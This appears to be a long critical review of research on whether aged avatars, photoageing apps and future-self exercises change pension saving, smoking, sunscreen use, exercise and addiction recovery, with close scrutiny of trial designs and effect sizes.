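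Seeing an aged avatar repeatedly may help. Some of the 97 students in the project's earlier conference paper built a web profile for their avatar and saw it several times during the course. Sims and colleagues report that, within this subset, students with an aged avatar scored higher on the final financial literacy quiz than those with an avatar of their current age. A better quiz score doesn't show that students will contribute to a pension, particularly if they have little money to spare.

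### Other messages to Mexican savers

Before the selfie trial, the ideas42 team had tested cheaper messages on Mexican savers, and some did about as well. In June 2017 they sent around 68,000 account holders their quarterly statements in different envelopes. One envelope showed an older couple with a phrase about caring for oneself in the future. In the following month, 0.37% of its recipients made a voluntary contribution, compared with 0.35% of those who received the standard envelope. An envelope with a printed deadline raised the figure to 0.54%, as did one with a photograph of a fund employee. The older couple were strangers, so we can't tell from this result how a personal portrait would have performed, but it suggests that a general reminder of old age does little.

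A text message about securing the family's future did better. In a trial with about 97,000 account holders in autumn 2016, 0.71% of those who received the message and a redesigned statement contributed over three months, against 0.49% of those who received the old statement and no text. The gain of 0.22 percentage points is almost the same as the selfie trial's 0.23, and it required no camera or ageing software. But the other four messages had no significant effect, so part of the family message's apparent success may be due to chance. Shah, Osborne and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying heterogeneity using recursive partitioning*, later used the text-message trial to look for differences in how savers respond. Innovations for Poverty Action's *SMS Messages to Increase Voluntary Retirement Contributions in Mexico* describes three further waves of tests with the pension regulator. Preliminary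 results from those tests showed no increase in transactions or amounts saved.

### Imagining old age without a picture

Hershfield's team had left open whether people need a portrait at all. In autumn 2017, Hershfield, Shah and colleagues tested an imagination exercise at a Mexican pension fund. They randomly assigned nearly 500 sales agents to different groups, and the agents met just over 8,000 account holders in three months. Some agents used a tablet app to ask clients about their hopes for later life. The app turned the answers into a short story about the client's future, which the client read aloud. The agent then asked whether the client wanted to sign up for automatic contributions.

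According to Fertig and colleagues, 2.20% of these clients signed up, compared with 0.11% of the control group. In a third group, whose members also thought about how their past decisions had shaped their present life, 1.36% signed up. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 60 people signed up in the first group, three in the control group and 35 in the third.

This result looks far more impressive than that of the selfie trial, where recurring deposits did not rise, but the published figures disagree. Shah's *Trying to save for retirement?* gives sign-up rates of 4.45% for the future group, twice the earlier number, and the same 0.11% for the control group, which is about a fortyfold increase. UCLA Anderson Review describes what appears to be the same trial with rates of about 3% and 1%, a threefold increase.

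Shah describes the outcome as people making a voluntary contribution, but according to a footnote in the 2018 report, clients had only completed the paperwork. None of the transactions went through during the study because of procedural problems at the fund. The trial therefore shows that more people agreed to save while sitting opposite a sales agent, but not that their accounts grew. Shah leaves open whether such exercises have a lasting effect.

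The randomisation also complicates the comparison. One persuasive agent could bring in many sign-ups, so 8,000 clients provide less independent evidence than 8,000 individually randomised clients would. Fertig and colleagues say the control group's agents told clients where they could contribute and what returns they might earn, whereas Shah says they asked whether the client would like to save. If only the other agents ended with a direct request to sign up, that request may explain part of the gap.

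The table sets the Mexican results side by side. The periods and outcomes differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

| Approach | Outcome | Comparison group | Treated group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged selfie | One-time contribution, one month | 1.45% | 1.69% | 0.23 |
| Text about the family | Voluntary contribution, three months | 0.49% | 0.71% | 0.22 |
| Envelope with a deadline | Voluntary contribution, one month | 0.35% | 0.54% | 0.19 |
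| Envelope with an older couple | Voluntary contribution, one month | 0.35% | 0.37% | 0.02 |
| Imagining old age with an agent | Paperwork for automatic saving | 0.11% | 2.20% | 2.09 |

### Appealing to a duty to one's future self

The question under the Mexican selfie called the client's older self "he", as if the client were being asked to help someone else. In *You Owe It to Yourself*, Bryan and Hershfield (2012) had tested that kind of appeal on Stanford University staff, using words alone. They reasoned that people who see their future self as another person might still save for that person if they feel close enough, as they make sacrifices for friends and relatives.

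The 185 employees in the analysis looked up the share of pay they were saving and used the overlapping circles to rate how close they felt to themselves at retirement age. Each then read a message urging them to save more, which ended by appealing either to their own long-term interest or, for half of them, to their responsibility to a future self who was "completely dependent on you". At least two weeks later, the researchers obtained the employees' saving rates from the university's benefits office.

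On average, the two messages did not differ reliably. The responsibility message worked better only for people who already felt close to their future self. For people one standard deviation above average in closeness, the predicted increase was 0.97 percentage points of pay with the responsibility message and 0.12 points with the self-interest message. For those one standard deviation below average, neither message had a reliable advantage.

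This is valuable evidence because the money was real, but it comes from an interaction in a small sample (p = .011), and such results often shrink in larger studies. The study also had no group that received no message. If the pattern is right, an appeal on behalf of one's future self works best on people who already feel close to that self, and they need it least. Showing a portrait first might help the others by making them feel closer to their future selves, which was Hershfield's original idea. Robalino and colleagues used both a portrait and an appeal but did not measure closeness, so their trial can't show whether the combination works this way.

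Bryan and Hershfield calculated that the difference of 0.85 points between the messages would be worth $68,797 by retirement to a 30-year-old on a median salary. The calculation assumes the higher saving rate lasts 35 years, but the researchers checked rates only a few weeks after the message. Research on automatic enrolment gives good reason to doubt such projections.

### Automatic enrolment as a yardstick

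Under automatic enrolment, an employer signs workers up for a pension plan unless they opt out, so workers don't need to picture the future or feel anything about it. For two decades this was the great success story of behavioural economics. InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find* cites an earlier estimate that it raised saving by 2.2% of income.

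Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tracked later outcomes in nine American workplace plans. Workers often change jobs, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. Workers who aren't enrolled automatically also tend to join eventually. In data from NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment began rose from about 25% in the first month to 80% by the twentieth.

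*Smaller than We Thought?* estimates the long-run gain from automatic enrolment at 0.6% of income after counting these later events. Automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate every year by default, adds 0.3%, but only 40% of workers with that default had their rate rise on the first escalation date. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that at firms that adopted both features together, the estimated gain fell from 3.5% of income under the earlier assumptions to 0.8% based on actual behaviour.

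Part of the remaining gain may come from borrowing. A large British study summarised in the Center for Retirement Research's *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?* found that extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the gain in pension saving, although a smaller study of American federal employees found little or no such effect. Robalino and colleagues recorded only what clients paid into their pension accounts, so nobody knows whether the selfie group borrowed more or saved less elsewhere.

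Even the reduced estimate for automatic enrolment is much larger than the effect in the selfie trial. For someone earning $50,000, 0.6% of income is $300 a year. The selfie invitations brought in about $1.20 per person in a single month, with an interval that includes zero. Incomes in Mexico are lower, but not by enough to account for the difference. The 2011 slider experiments raised hypothetical saving by 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points of pay, two to three times the long-run effect of automatic enrolment on actual saving.

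Aged photographs might still help people who can't be enrolled in a savings plan by default. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* explains that the United States now requires automatic enrolment in most new workplace plans. But a default needs an employer who can deduct money from pay, and about 60% of Mexican workers are self-employed or work informally. Robalino and colleagues present the aged photograph as a complement for such workers. Their trial did not include many of them, because about 80% of its clients were receiving compulsory contributions from an employer, and every client already had the savings app on their phone.

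## Do images of a future self change health behaviour?

Health habits have no equivalent of automatic enrolment, so a teenager has to put on her own sunscreen every morning and a smoker has to turn down each cigarette. Researchers have tried to change such habits with pictures of people's own faces and bodies, which work in different ways. A photoageing app shows a consequence of behaviour, such as what years of smoking could do to the user's skin. An exercise avatar shows the benefit of an action by growing slimmer as the user exercises. An age-progressed avatar makes the older self feel real, which was Hershfield's idea.

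The discounting formula, V = A / (1 + kD), separates three effects an image can have. A face damaged by smoking changes A, how much the smoker thinks is at stake. An avatar that slims within minutes makes D, the delay, seem close to zero. Hershfield hoped that portraits would lower k, the person's impatience. A health trial can therefore succeed without supporting his explanation. The most successful trials showed people a consequence or a payoff.

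### Faces aged by smoking and sun

The best-measured result comes from eight pharmacies in Perth, Australia. *Internet-Based Photoaging Within Australian Pharmacies to Promote Smoking Cessation* (Burford, Jiwa and colleagues, 2013) reports on 160 smokers aged 18 to 30, who all received two minutes of standard advice on quitting. Half also saw portraits of themselves aged as a lifelong smoker and as a non-smoker. Six months later, 22 of the 80 people who had seen portraits said they had quit, compared with 5 of the 80 who had not. The researchers asked those who said they had quit to take a carbon monoxide breath test, and 11 people in the portrait group passed, compared with one in the control group. The difference in confirmed quitting is 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 20.

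Fewer than half of the 27 people who said they had quit smoking passed a test, which detects only recent smoking. Some may have quit but declined to take the test, and people who had enjoyed the portraits may have been more willing to come in for it, which would exaggerate the gap.

The groups differed somewhat at the start. The researcher assigned people by alternate weeks, so she or he knew which group each recruit would join. More people in the portrait group cared about their appearance, and 19 of them smoked one cigarette a day, compared with 11 in the control group. When Burford and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the p-value for confirmed quitting rose from .003 to .03. The portrait group also got about five more minutes of a pharmacist's attention. The result is promising and the method is cheap, at about AU$46 per extra confirmed quitter, but the trial needs repeating with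 proper random assignment.

Larger trials have taken place in schools, where medical students gave lessons that included a photoageing app. In each trial, researchers randomly assigned whole classes to receive the lesson or no lesson, and pupils reported their own behaviour in questionnaires. Brinker, Owczarek and colleagues (2017) tested smoking lessons in Germany (*A Medical Student-Delivered Smoking Prevention Program, Education Against Tobacco, for Secondary Schools*), and Lisboa, Bernardes-Souza and colleagues (2019) tested them in Brazil (*A Smoking Prevention Program Delivered by Medical Students to Secondary Schools*). Brinker, Faria and colleagues (2020) tested lessons on sunscreen use, also in Brazil (*Effect of a Face-Aging Mobile App–Based Intervention on Skin Cancer Protection Behavior*).

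| Trial | Pupils at start | Lost to follow-up | Outcome | Lesson group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,504 | 52% | Smoking, start to 12 months | 3.0% to 5.8% | 3.1% to 7.2% |
| Brazil | 2,348 | 42% | Smoking, start to 12 months | 14.1% to 15.6% | 11.0% to 20.9% |
| Brazil | 1,573 | 11% | Daily sunscreen, start to 6 months | 15.0% to 22.9% | 14.9% to 14.5% |

The German trial found no significant effect. Brinker and colleagues attribute this to the loss of many pupils' data after a change to the identification codes made their questionnaires impossible to match. But even if they had traced all 1,504 pupils and found the same percentages, the final gap of 1.5 percentage points would have been within the range of chance.

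The Brazilian smoking trial did find a significant effect. Smoking rose by 8.1 percentage points less in the lesson group than in the control group, with an interval of 3.5 to 12.7. But the gap between the groups at the final survey was 5.3 points. The larger figure also reflects a lower starting rate among the control pupils who remained, which resulted from dropout. About 17% of the pupils in each group smoked when the trial began, but 63% of the smokers in the control group dropped out, compared with 52% in the lesson group. With so many smokers missing, it's hard to know the true size of the effect.

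The sunscreen trial is the most convincing of the three. Its researchers had published their choice of main outcome in advance, and they lost far fewer pupils. In the 45-minute lesson, the app altered pupils' selfies to show up to 25 years of sun damage, and the medical students projected the altered faces in front of the class. Daily sunscreen use rose by 8.2 percentage points relative to the control group (interval 4.2 to 12.2). Of the pupils who had the lesson, 17% dropped out, against 6% of the control group. Brinker and colleagues suggest that seeing their damaged faces on a screen, or being teased, may have upset some of them. If we count every missing pupil as someone who didn't use sunscreen, the gap at six months is still 5.3 points.

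The control classes had no lesson in any of these trials, so it's unclear how much the aged faces contributed to the results. In Germany, for example, pupils also met a patient with a smoking-related lung disease. Pupils who have had a lesson on sunscreen also know which answers the researchers want. *Evaluating the Impact of a Photoaging App versus School-Based Educational Intervention* (Al-Mahrouqi, Al-Ghailani and colleagues, 2025) did compare an app used at home with a lesson, among 188 adolescents in Oman. In the app group, 96% said they would definitely refuse tobacco from a friend, against 84% in the lesson group, but this measures intention rather than behaviour.

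The trials also differ in who responded. The sunscreen effect was 12.8 points among girls and a statistically insignificant 3.3 among boys, but in the Brazilian smoking trial the effect was significant among boys and not among girls. The sunscreen result alone might suggest that photoageing works through worries about looks that girls feel more strongly.

### Avatars that slim as you exercise

In *Virtual Self-Modeling*, Fox and Bailenson (2009) showed students a virtual body with their own face at its present age. The first of three experiments involved 63 students, whom they had photographed about six weeks earlier for what seemed to be an unrelated study. Wearing a virtual reality headset, each student did 36 repetitions of an arm exercise with light weights, stood still for two minutes and could then exercise more or stop. For one group, the avatar became 1% narrower with each repetition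 and 1% wider with every three seconds of standing still. These students did an average of 16 voluntary repetitions, compared with 1.7 for those whose avatar stayed the same and 0.6 for those who saw an empty room.

In the second experiment, 53 people marched on the spot while watching an avatar change weight. The avatar had either their own face or a stranger's. Those who saw their own face averaged 62 voluntary repetitions, compared with 28 for the others. Whether the avatar lost weight with exercise or gained it with inactivity made no detectable difference. Every avatar changed weight in one of these ways, so the experiment couldn't measure how much either change added.

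These outcomes were measured directly, but only over a few minutes in a laboratory. In the third experiment, 73 students spent about five minutes watching their own avatar run on a treadmill, their own avatar stand about, or a stranger's avatar run. A day later they reported their exercise since the session. Those who had watched themselves run reported an average of 142 minutes, compared with 62 for those who had watched themselves stand about and 67 for those who had watched a stranger run. No student guessed the purpose of the study, which counts against the idea that they were trying to please the researchers. However, 142 minutes of exercise in a day is a lot even for active students, and nobody checked the answers. The groups did not differ in walking, cycling or climbing stairs.

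The slimming avatar shows false results immediately, which removes the delay that makes exercise unattractive. Thirty-six repetitions with two-pound weights made the virtual body about a third narrower, which no real workout does. Fox and Bailenson wondered how such instant results would affect people's confidence in the long run, once their real bodies failed to keep up. An exercise company could choose how much weight the avatar loses for a given amount of effort.

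### Making the older self feel real

Researchers have tested Hershfield's own mechanism on health behaviour mainly in small groups of people whose habits were already harming them. Van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior*, studied 24 convicted male offenders with an average age of 24. In virtual reality, each man alternated between his present body and one ten years older. As his present self, he picked habits that applied to him, such as drug use or regular exercise. As his older self, he sorted them into helpful and harmful, then recorded advice, which he heard after returning to his present body.

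A week later, the 21 men who answered again reported slightly fewer self-defeating behaviours, an average of 2.8 compared with 3.3. The p-value was .07 on a one-tailed test, or about .13 on a two-tailed one. The team afterwards looked at separate behaviours and found that the number of men who reported drinking alcohol had fallen from 11 to 6, and the number who reported spending more than they intended had fallen from 15 to 11. These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests.

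The trial had no randomised control group. The team later questioned 23 other offenders twice, a week apart, without the virtual reality session, and found no significant change. But these men reported fewer self-defeating behaviours at the start (2.3 on average), so they had less room to improve.

The men's answers about their future selves are more informative. Immediately after the session they pictured their older selves more vividly, and those whose vividness rose most also reported the largest improvement in behaviour. Their feelings of connectedness and similarity did not change significantly. In Hershfield's account, vividness has to lead to connectedness. In this group vividness seems to have risen alone, though a sample of 24 could easily be too small to detect a modest change in connectedness or similarity. Van Gelder's group has since tested progress towards goals in a larger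 randomised trial with students, reported in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, 2026).

One addiction study used future selves that talked. Shen, Nelson and Oberlin (2022), in *Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference*, built three avatars for each of 21 people in early recovery from alcohol or drug addiction. One showed the participant at their current age, and two showed them 15 years older, one worn down by continued drug use and the other healthy. The future selves spoke from a mostly fixed script in a synthetic imitation of the participant's voice, and mentioned loved ones and personal goals from an earlier interview. The session lasted about six minutes. For the next 30 days, participants received a daily text message with a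 picture of their healthy older self and a question about how confident they were of staying abstinent.

On average 39 days after the session, 18 of the 21 participants (86%) were still abstinent. The team checked with breath and urine tests, except for two people whom they could reach only by phone. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports in its summary of the pilot that participants also became more willing to wait for larger rewards. Many of the participants would probably have stayed abstinent without the session, because they had already been abstinent for 74 days on average and were attending about 24 recovery meetings or appointments a month. There was also no control group, so the result is weak evidence that the session helped, even though Shen and colleagues cite relapse rates that can exceed 90% within three months of treatment.

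A controlled trial should give a better answer. According to Veeva's *Enhancing prospective thinking in early recovery*, a copy of the trial's registration, the control group spends five minutes in the virtual park where the avatars appear but does not meet them. Syfrah, another site that republishes registrations, lists drug use and abstinence after 30 days and six months among the main outcomes, and gives 1 May 2026 as the date of the last visit. No abstinence results appear to have been published yet, but Oberlin (2026) has published a brain-imaging study in which people in recovery watched videos of their talking future selves. Regions involved in self-reflection and in imagining the future became active, as one would expect of people who had just been told to think about what they were seeing. This activity does not show whether the videos affect relapse.

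The developers also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Indiana University's *IU researcher creates virtual reality experiences to aid substance use disorder recovery* (2022) reports a startup to develop the technology and more than $4.9 million in funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Another related trial of Syfrah, in people recovering from opioid addiction, is registered with the goal of demonstrating the product's "commercial potential". Such interests are common in medical research, but they are a reason to wait for the controlled results.

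### Imagining an event without a picture

*Putting prospection into practice* defines episodic future thinking, which needs no software, as imagining personal future events in great detail. For example, a woman might imagine the music, the speeches and her sore feet at her daughter's wedding next June, rather than just knowing in general terms that she will be there. In experiments, people usually imagine such events and then choose between rewards or foods.

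Colton, Connors and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice*, pooled 12 studies with 951 adults who were overweight or obese (a body mass index of 25 or more). Compared with control exercises, episodic future thinking made people 0.55 standard deviations more patient in choices about rewards and improved their food choices by 0.31 standard deviations. The food-choice result means that about 62% of people who had imagined their future chose better than the average person in the control group.

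This evidence is firmer than any from studies of older selves in virtual reality, because it comes from many more people and from comparisons with other exercises. But it is evidence about food choices. Weight was not one of the two outcomes Colton and colleagues pooled, and someone who picks a better snack after an exercise may eat more at dinner. They also found larger gains in patience when the imagined events were about as far ahead as the rewards on offer, so the exercise may make that part of the future easier to think about without changing general patience much. However, more distant events predicted better food choices.

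Shen and colleagues argue that a future self should be more widely useful than an imagined event, since the same self will be present at every future event. They also note that episodic future thinking works best when the events are positive. Photoageing apps show people something unpleasant, so the two methods probably work differently.

Pictures may help people who find it hard to imagine things. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* points out that imagination exercises depend on ability and motivation, which vary from person to person. But in *Digital future-self interventions to promote physical activity*, Penfornis, Nooren and colleagues (2025) showed ten inactive people aged 47 to 70 prototypes of an avatar and a mental imagery exercise. The group found mental imagery more appealing and expected it to work better, though the opinions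 of ten people can't establish which approach is more effective.

### Why sunscreen is a poor guide to surgery

Even the sunscreen lesson changed some behaviours much more than others. The largest effect was on the least demanding one: the share of pupils who had examined their own skin at least once in six months rose by 26 percentage points relative to the control group. Daily sunscreen use rose by 8 points, and recent tanning fell by 4. Among girls who had the lesson, tanning dropped from 24% to 13% after three months but was back at 20% after six. Brinker and colleagues suggest that taking up a healthy habit is easier than giving up a bad one, especially one with an immediate benefit such as looking tanned.

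Nearly everyone also agrees on how sunscreen use should change. Dermatologists would advise almost any teenager in southeastern Brazil to use more, and a pupil who uses it needlessly wastes only a little money and can stop the next day. Smoking is much harder to change, but the right direction is just as clear. Researchers can therefore count any increase in sunscreen use or decrease in smoking as a success.

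A decision about an operation is different. If a 60-year-old is considering a replacement for a painful knee, a designer could show her an older self who walks easily after surgery, or one who still limps after a complication. Both futures are possible, and the right choice depends on how likely each is for her and how much pain she can put up with meanwhile. Feeling closer to her older self doesn't help her choose between the options, because that older self will live with the results of either one. Hershfield's mechanism favours one option only when the sacrifice comes now and the benefit comes later, as with a pension contribution.

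Medication adds the problem of small probabilities. Suppose a daily pill prevents a heart attack in 2 out of every 100 people who take it for ten years, and causes lasting muscle pain in 5. A portrait can show a healthy 70-year-old who took the pill or a sick one who did not. It can't easily show that for most people the pill would make no difference to either outcome. An image presents one future as if it were certain. This does little harm when the decision is about sunscreen, but much more when it is about a drug whose benefits and side effects are both uncertain.

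Images of a future self could also distort insurance decisions. A policy that pays for nursing care is worth most to people who become frail, so an insurer would benefit from showing customers a frail older self. Whether the policy is a good buy depends on the premium, the customer's savings and her actual risk, none of which the image shows.

None of the trials described here asked anyone to choose an operation, a prescription drug or an insurance policy. A study elsewhere may have done so, but research on future selves and health has been mostly about habits. The addiction work comes closest in its stakes, but its participants had decided to stop using drugs before they put on the headset. A trial of a real medical choice would also need to measure whether patients understood the risks, whether the choice fitted what they cared about, and whether they regretted it years later, not just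 how many had the operation.

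## When does the effect fade, fail or reverse?

Most experiments have measured what people chose within minutes or days of meeting an older self, but saving, exercising and studying go on for years. The best evidence on later effects comes from FutureU, a Dutch research programme. Its researchers gave students three weeks of contact with an older self and followed them for another six months.

### Three weeks with an older self

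Van Gelder and colleagues randomly divided 321 first-year students into three groups of 107. All of them set goals for the coming year, month and week with a researcher's help. The control group got no further support. Students in the other two groups also worked with avatars of themselves aged by ten years. One group used a phone app for about five minutes a day, and the other had three half-hour sessions in virtual reality, about a week apart.

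Both versions followed the same plan. In the first week, students described their future self's job, skills and accomplishments. In the second, they looked at a current problem from that self's point of view. In the third, they compared their goals with the obstacles in the way and planned how to deal with those obstacles. In the virtual reality version, a student read a question aloud, pulled a lever to "travel" to the future and answered a recording of the question from inside the older body, so all the advice came from the student.

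The table shows how much each group changed compared with the control group, in standard deviations. Positive numbers are changes in the direction the researchers wanted.

| Outcome | App, three weeks | App, next six months | Virtual reality, three weeks | Virtual reality, next six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 0.49 | -0.36 | 0.35 | -0.23 |
| Connectedness | 0.43 | -0.36 | 0.43 | -0.32 |
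| Valence | 0.44 | -0.17 | 0.44 | -0.13 |
| Future orientation | 0.16 | -0.18 | 0.18 | -0.25 |
| Self-defeating behaviour | -0.02 | -0.08 | -0.07 | 0.04 |

All three parts of future self-continuity rose during the programme. A gain of 0.43 puts the average user above about two-thirds of the control group. Van Gelder and colleagues describe the later decline as slight, but over the two periods combined, vividness and connectedness rose by only about 0.1, between a sixth and a third of their original gains.

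The gain in valence held up better, and its later falls could have been due to chance. But valence is the component most weakly linked to people's choices. In the 2009 studies, for example, liking one's future self did not reliably predict patience. The FutureU team also measured valence with a single question about how students felt about their future, which is not quite the same as their feelings about their future self.

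Future orientation, or how much people think ahead, plan and consider consequences, stayed level in the app and virtual reality groups. The control group's score dipped but had caught up by six months. The programme seems to have protected students from a temporary dip.

Neither version had a detectable effect on self-defeating behaviour, impulsivity or grades. The grades result is especially useful because the team took grades from university records rather than from students' reports. The behaviour measure was cruder. Students reported how often in the past week they had done each of 15 things, such as missing classes, but the researchers counted only whether they had done each one at all, so a student who went from missing five classes to missing one would have shown no improvement.

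The only large effect was on weekly goals, where students in the virtual reality group improved by 0.88 standard deviations more than the control group, while the app made no difference. But the virtual reality students also saw a researcher every week, who helped them set the next goal and checked that it was specific and achievable. App users also met an older self, but worked alone. Van Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that the human help could explain the whole difference. Only one of the three statements averaged into the score was about achieving the goal; the others were about thinking of it often and working hard. The weekly goals were meant as steps towards a monthly goal, but neither group did better at achieving the monthly goal.

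The Max Planck Society's *VR simulations can enhance long-term thinking* (2026), a press release on the trial, suggests that immersive experiences may turn a change of mindset "into real-world action". It mentions the in-person guidance only as a possible reason why the app did worse.

The programme achieved the first step in Hershfield's explanation by making students feel more connected to their older selves, which the small study of offenders had failed to show. It did not achieve the second, a lasting change in behaviour. But his theory may predict only a small change here. Among the Stanford students in 2009, feeling similar to the future self correlated with patience at .42. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, raising connectedness by 0.43 standard deviations would raise patience by only about 0.18. A simple comparison between groups of 107 can reliably detect differences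 of about 0.38 or more. The trial therefore counts against a large effect on students' daily lives but can't rule out a small one.

The sample also limits the conclusions. Nearly nine in ten participants were women, almost all studied education or psychology, and they may already have been unusually good at planning ahead. By the six-month survey, 88 of the 321 had dropped out or failed to answer in time.

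Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that booster sessions could maintain the gains, and that an app could deliver these sessions cheaply. But keeping people interested may be hard. The share of app users who checked in every day fell from 41% in the first week to 17% by the third.

### A fall in commitment

In an earlier pilot with 176 students, those who used a prototype of the app became less committed to their goal for the year. Their commitment fell by 0.68 standard deviations compared with the control group over three weeks, and the gap was almost as large three months later.

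The exercise on obstacles may have convinced some students that their goal was out of reach, or three weeks of thinking about the future may have changed what they wanted. In the second case, a drop in commitment isn't necessarily harmful, since a student who realises she doesn't want to be a lawyer should become less committed to law school. The pilot did not record whether students had changed their goals.

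The pilot's drop in commitment did not recur in the larger trial, where the differences were small and well within the range of chance. The prototype may have had a fault that the team later fixed, or the pilot result may have been a fluke. The drop is still a reason to measure whether people keep their goals, as well as how close they feel to an older self.

### Does an aged avatar add anything to imagination?

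Hershfield's team thought a picture would help because many people find it hard to imagine being older. Benjamin Ganschow and colleagues tested this in *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one’s future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, using an exercise adapted from psychotherapy. Each participant chose a goal to achieve within ten years. He sat opposite an empty chair, asked his future self a question, then moved to the other chair and answered as the man who had achieved the goal. After ten questions, he picked one new behaviour to start in the coming week.

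The 90 participants, all male students, did this in one of three ways. Some used real chairs in a laboratory and others used virtual chairs in a virtual room, with the other chair empty in both cases. The rest used the virtual room with avatars of their present and older selves, and could look out from the older body. This design separates the effect of the aged avatar from the novelty of wearing a headset, which most earlier experiments could not do.

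A week later, 78% of the men who had used real chairs said they had started the behaviour and meant to continue, compared with 76% with the aged avatar and 68% in virtual reality without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The avatar also didn't strengthen the men's feelings of continuity with their future selves more than the other versions did.

With about 30 men per group, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit. The 95% interval for the avatar's effect compared with the real chairs runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 19 points better. The experiment also had no control group that skipped the exercise. Ganschow and colleagues compare the overall follow-through rate of 73% with the roughly 50% found in other research on health habits, but these men had chosen their own behaviour and knew that someone would ask about it.

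An earlier experiment by the same group does not show that virtual reality works better than real chairs. It compared real chairs, virtual chairs and no exercise among 93 students, without any aged avatars. The virtual version significantly raised connectedness, similarity, vividness and liking, while the real chairs significantly raised only vividness and liking. But a direct comparison of the two versions found no significant difference on any of the four measures. Students in the virtual group had also started with a clearer picture of their future selves.

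Neither experiment supported the idea that technology helps people with weak imaginations most. In both, how vividly participants could picture scenes such as a rising sun did not predict who gained from virtual reality. The Netspar thesis also found no advantage for a picture. An aged avatar may still help by getting people to do an exercise they would otherwise skip, even if it doesn't make the exercise work better.

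Timing may explain why the avatar did better in 2011. Ganschow and colleagues note that the earlier experiments measured choices straight after people saw the older self, whereas their own participants had to act during the following week, when they may no longer have been thinking about the face. This fits the Chilean field experiment, *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings*, in which the extra investment was short-lived. The timing explanation suggests showing a portrait when someone is about to set a pension contribution rather than a week earlier. But it comes from comparing different studies. To test it properly, researchers would need to show everyone the same portrait and randomly vary how long they wait before deciding.

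### Feeling connected and feeling similar

Surprisingly, among the 90 men, those who felt more connected to their future self after the exercise were more likely to follow through, but those who felt more similar to it were less likely to. Researchers often average the answers to the two overlapping-circle questions that measure these feelings, but in this sample the answers agreed too poorly to combine.

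The odds of following through were 2.2 times as high for each extra point of connectedness on the seven-point scale, but 0.46 times as high for each extra point of similarity. One more point of connectedness alone would raise the rate from the average of 73% to about 86%, while one more point of similarity alone would lower it from 73% to about 56%. A man who gained a point on both would have almost the same odds as before.

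Yet similarity to the future self was the item that best predicted patience in 2009. The two results may differ because the tasks were different. A person deciding whether to wait for money doesn't need to change, and may be more generous to a future self who resembles them. Someone who wants to finish a doctorate or get fit is trying to change, and may see less reason to act if they already feel much like the person they want to become. Ganschow and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people act when they feel connected to a future self and also notice how they differ from it.

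If this is right, the FutureU results are harder to interpret, because van Gelder's team combined the two questions into one connectedness score. A rise in that score could hide two effects that cancel out. However, the finding contradicted the researchers' expectation that similarity would help, and they had not preregistered the analysis. People who score high on one question also tend to score high on the other, so the estimates depend heavily on the few men whose answers differed. The result needs repeating before anyone designs an avatar around it.

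### A general reminder of old age

A pension provider would not need customers' photographs to encourage saving if any reminder of old age did so. Marques, Mariano and colleagues (2018) tested written reminders on Portuguese students in *Are You Talking To the Future Me*. In the first experiment, 73 students read a printed page that looked like a bank's website and advertised either a savings plan labelled "Future aging" or a debit card. Half of the students then rated statements about their own future, such as "Most of my life still lies ahead of me." All the students said how much of an imaginary €1,000 they would put into a retirement fund.

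Among students who had thought about their own future, those who read the ageing page saved more (p = .009). Among the rest, the page made no reliable difference, though those who read it saved slightly less on average (p = .096). Marques and colleagues concluded that a reminder of ageing has to feel personal to increase saving, and that an impersonal one might even reduce it.

The comparison is flawed because an advertisement for a savings plan brings to mind saving as well as old age, while an advertisement for a debit card brings to mind neither. The second experiment, with 90 students, therefore added a savings plan labelled just "Future". Among students who had thought about their own future, the word "aging" still seemed to raise retirement saving, but the evidence was weaker (p = .064). The extra money came mostly from the checking account, and the amount set aside for a party did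 not change detectably. The same may have happened in the 2011 virtual mirror experiment.

Stockdale and Sanders then repeated the test with 219 people in Britain, three times as many as in the first Portuguese experiment. The ageing page did not increase saving, whether or not people had first been thinking about their own future. They suggest that differences in method and culture may explain the result. The simpler explanation is that the original effect was much smaller than it looked, or absent.

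Pictures may work better than text. Marques and colleagues describe an experiment by Israel, Rosenboim and Shavit (2014) in which general pictures of ageing made students more interested in delayed rewards, while text did not. But the Mexican envelope with an older couple on it had little effect, and Hershfield's comparison of people's own aged faces with a stranger's was too small to show whether one's own face works better. The case for using a personal face therefore rests more on the failure of general reminders than on direct proof of its advantage.

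### People who dislike what they see

Some people find their aged face upsetting, and in Yeung and Chung's Hong Kong study, those people felt less close to their future self. A portrait meant to make them feel closer could have the opposite effect.

*The effects of age-morphing technology on older adult issue campaigns* (Lee and Hon, 2022) cites a 2016 experiment by Rittenour and Cohen as evidence that vivid aged images can produce negative feelings. According to Parker (2017), a summary of the experiment on a blog about hospice and nursing homes, people who saw their own face age reported more anxiety about ageing and judged older people less competent. They were also more likely than people who saw a stranger age to deny that the image was authentic. Someone who doesn't accept the face as their own has little reason to save for that older self. But *How Age Morphed Images Make Me Feel*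 (2020) points to other studies in which aged images made people more sympathetic towards older people.

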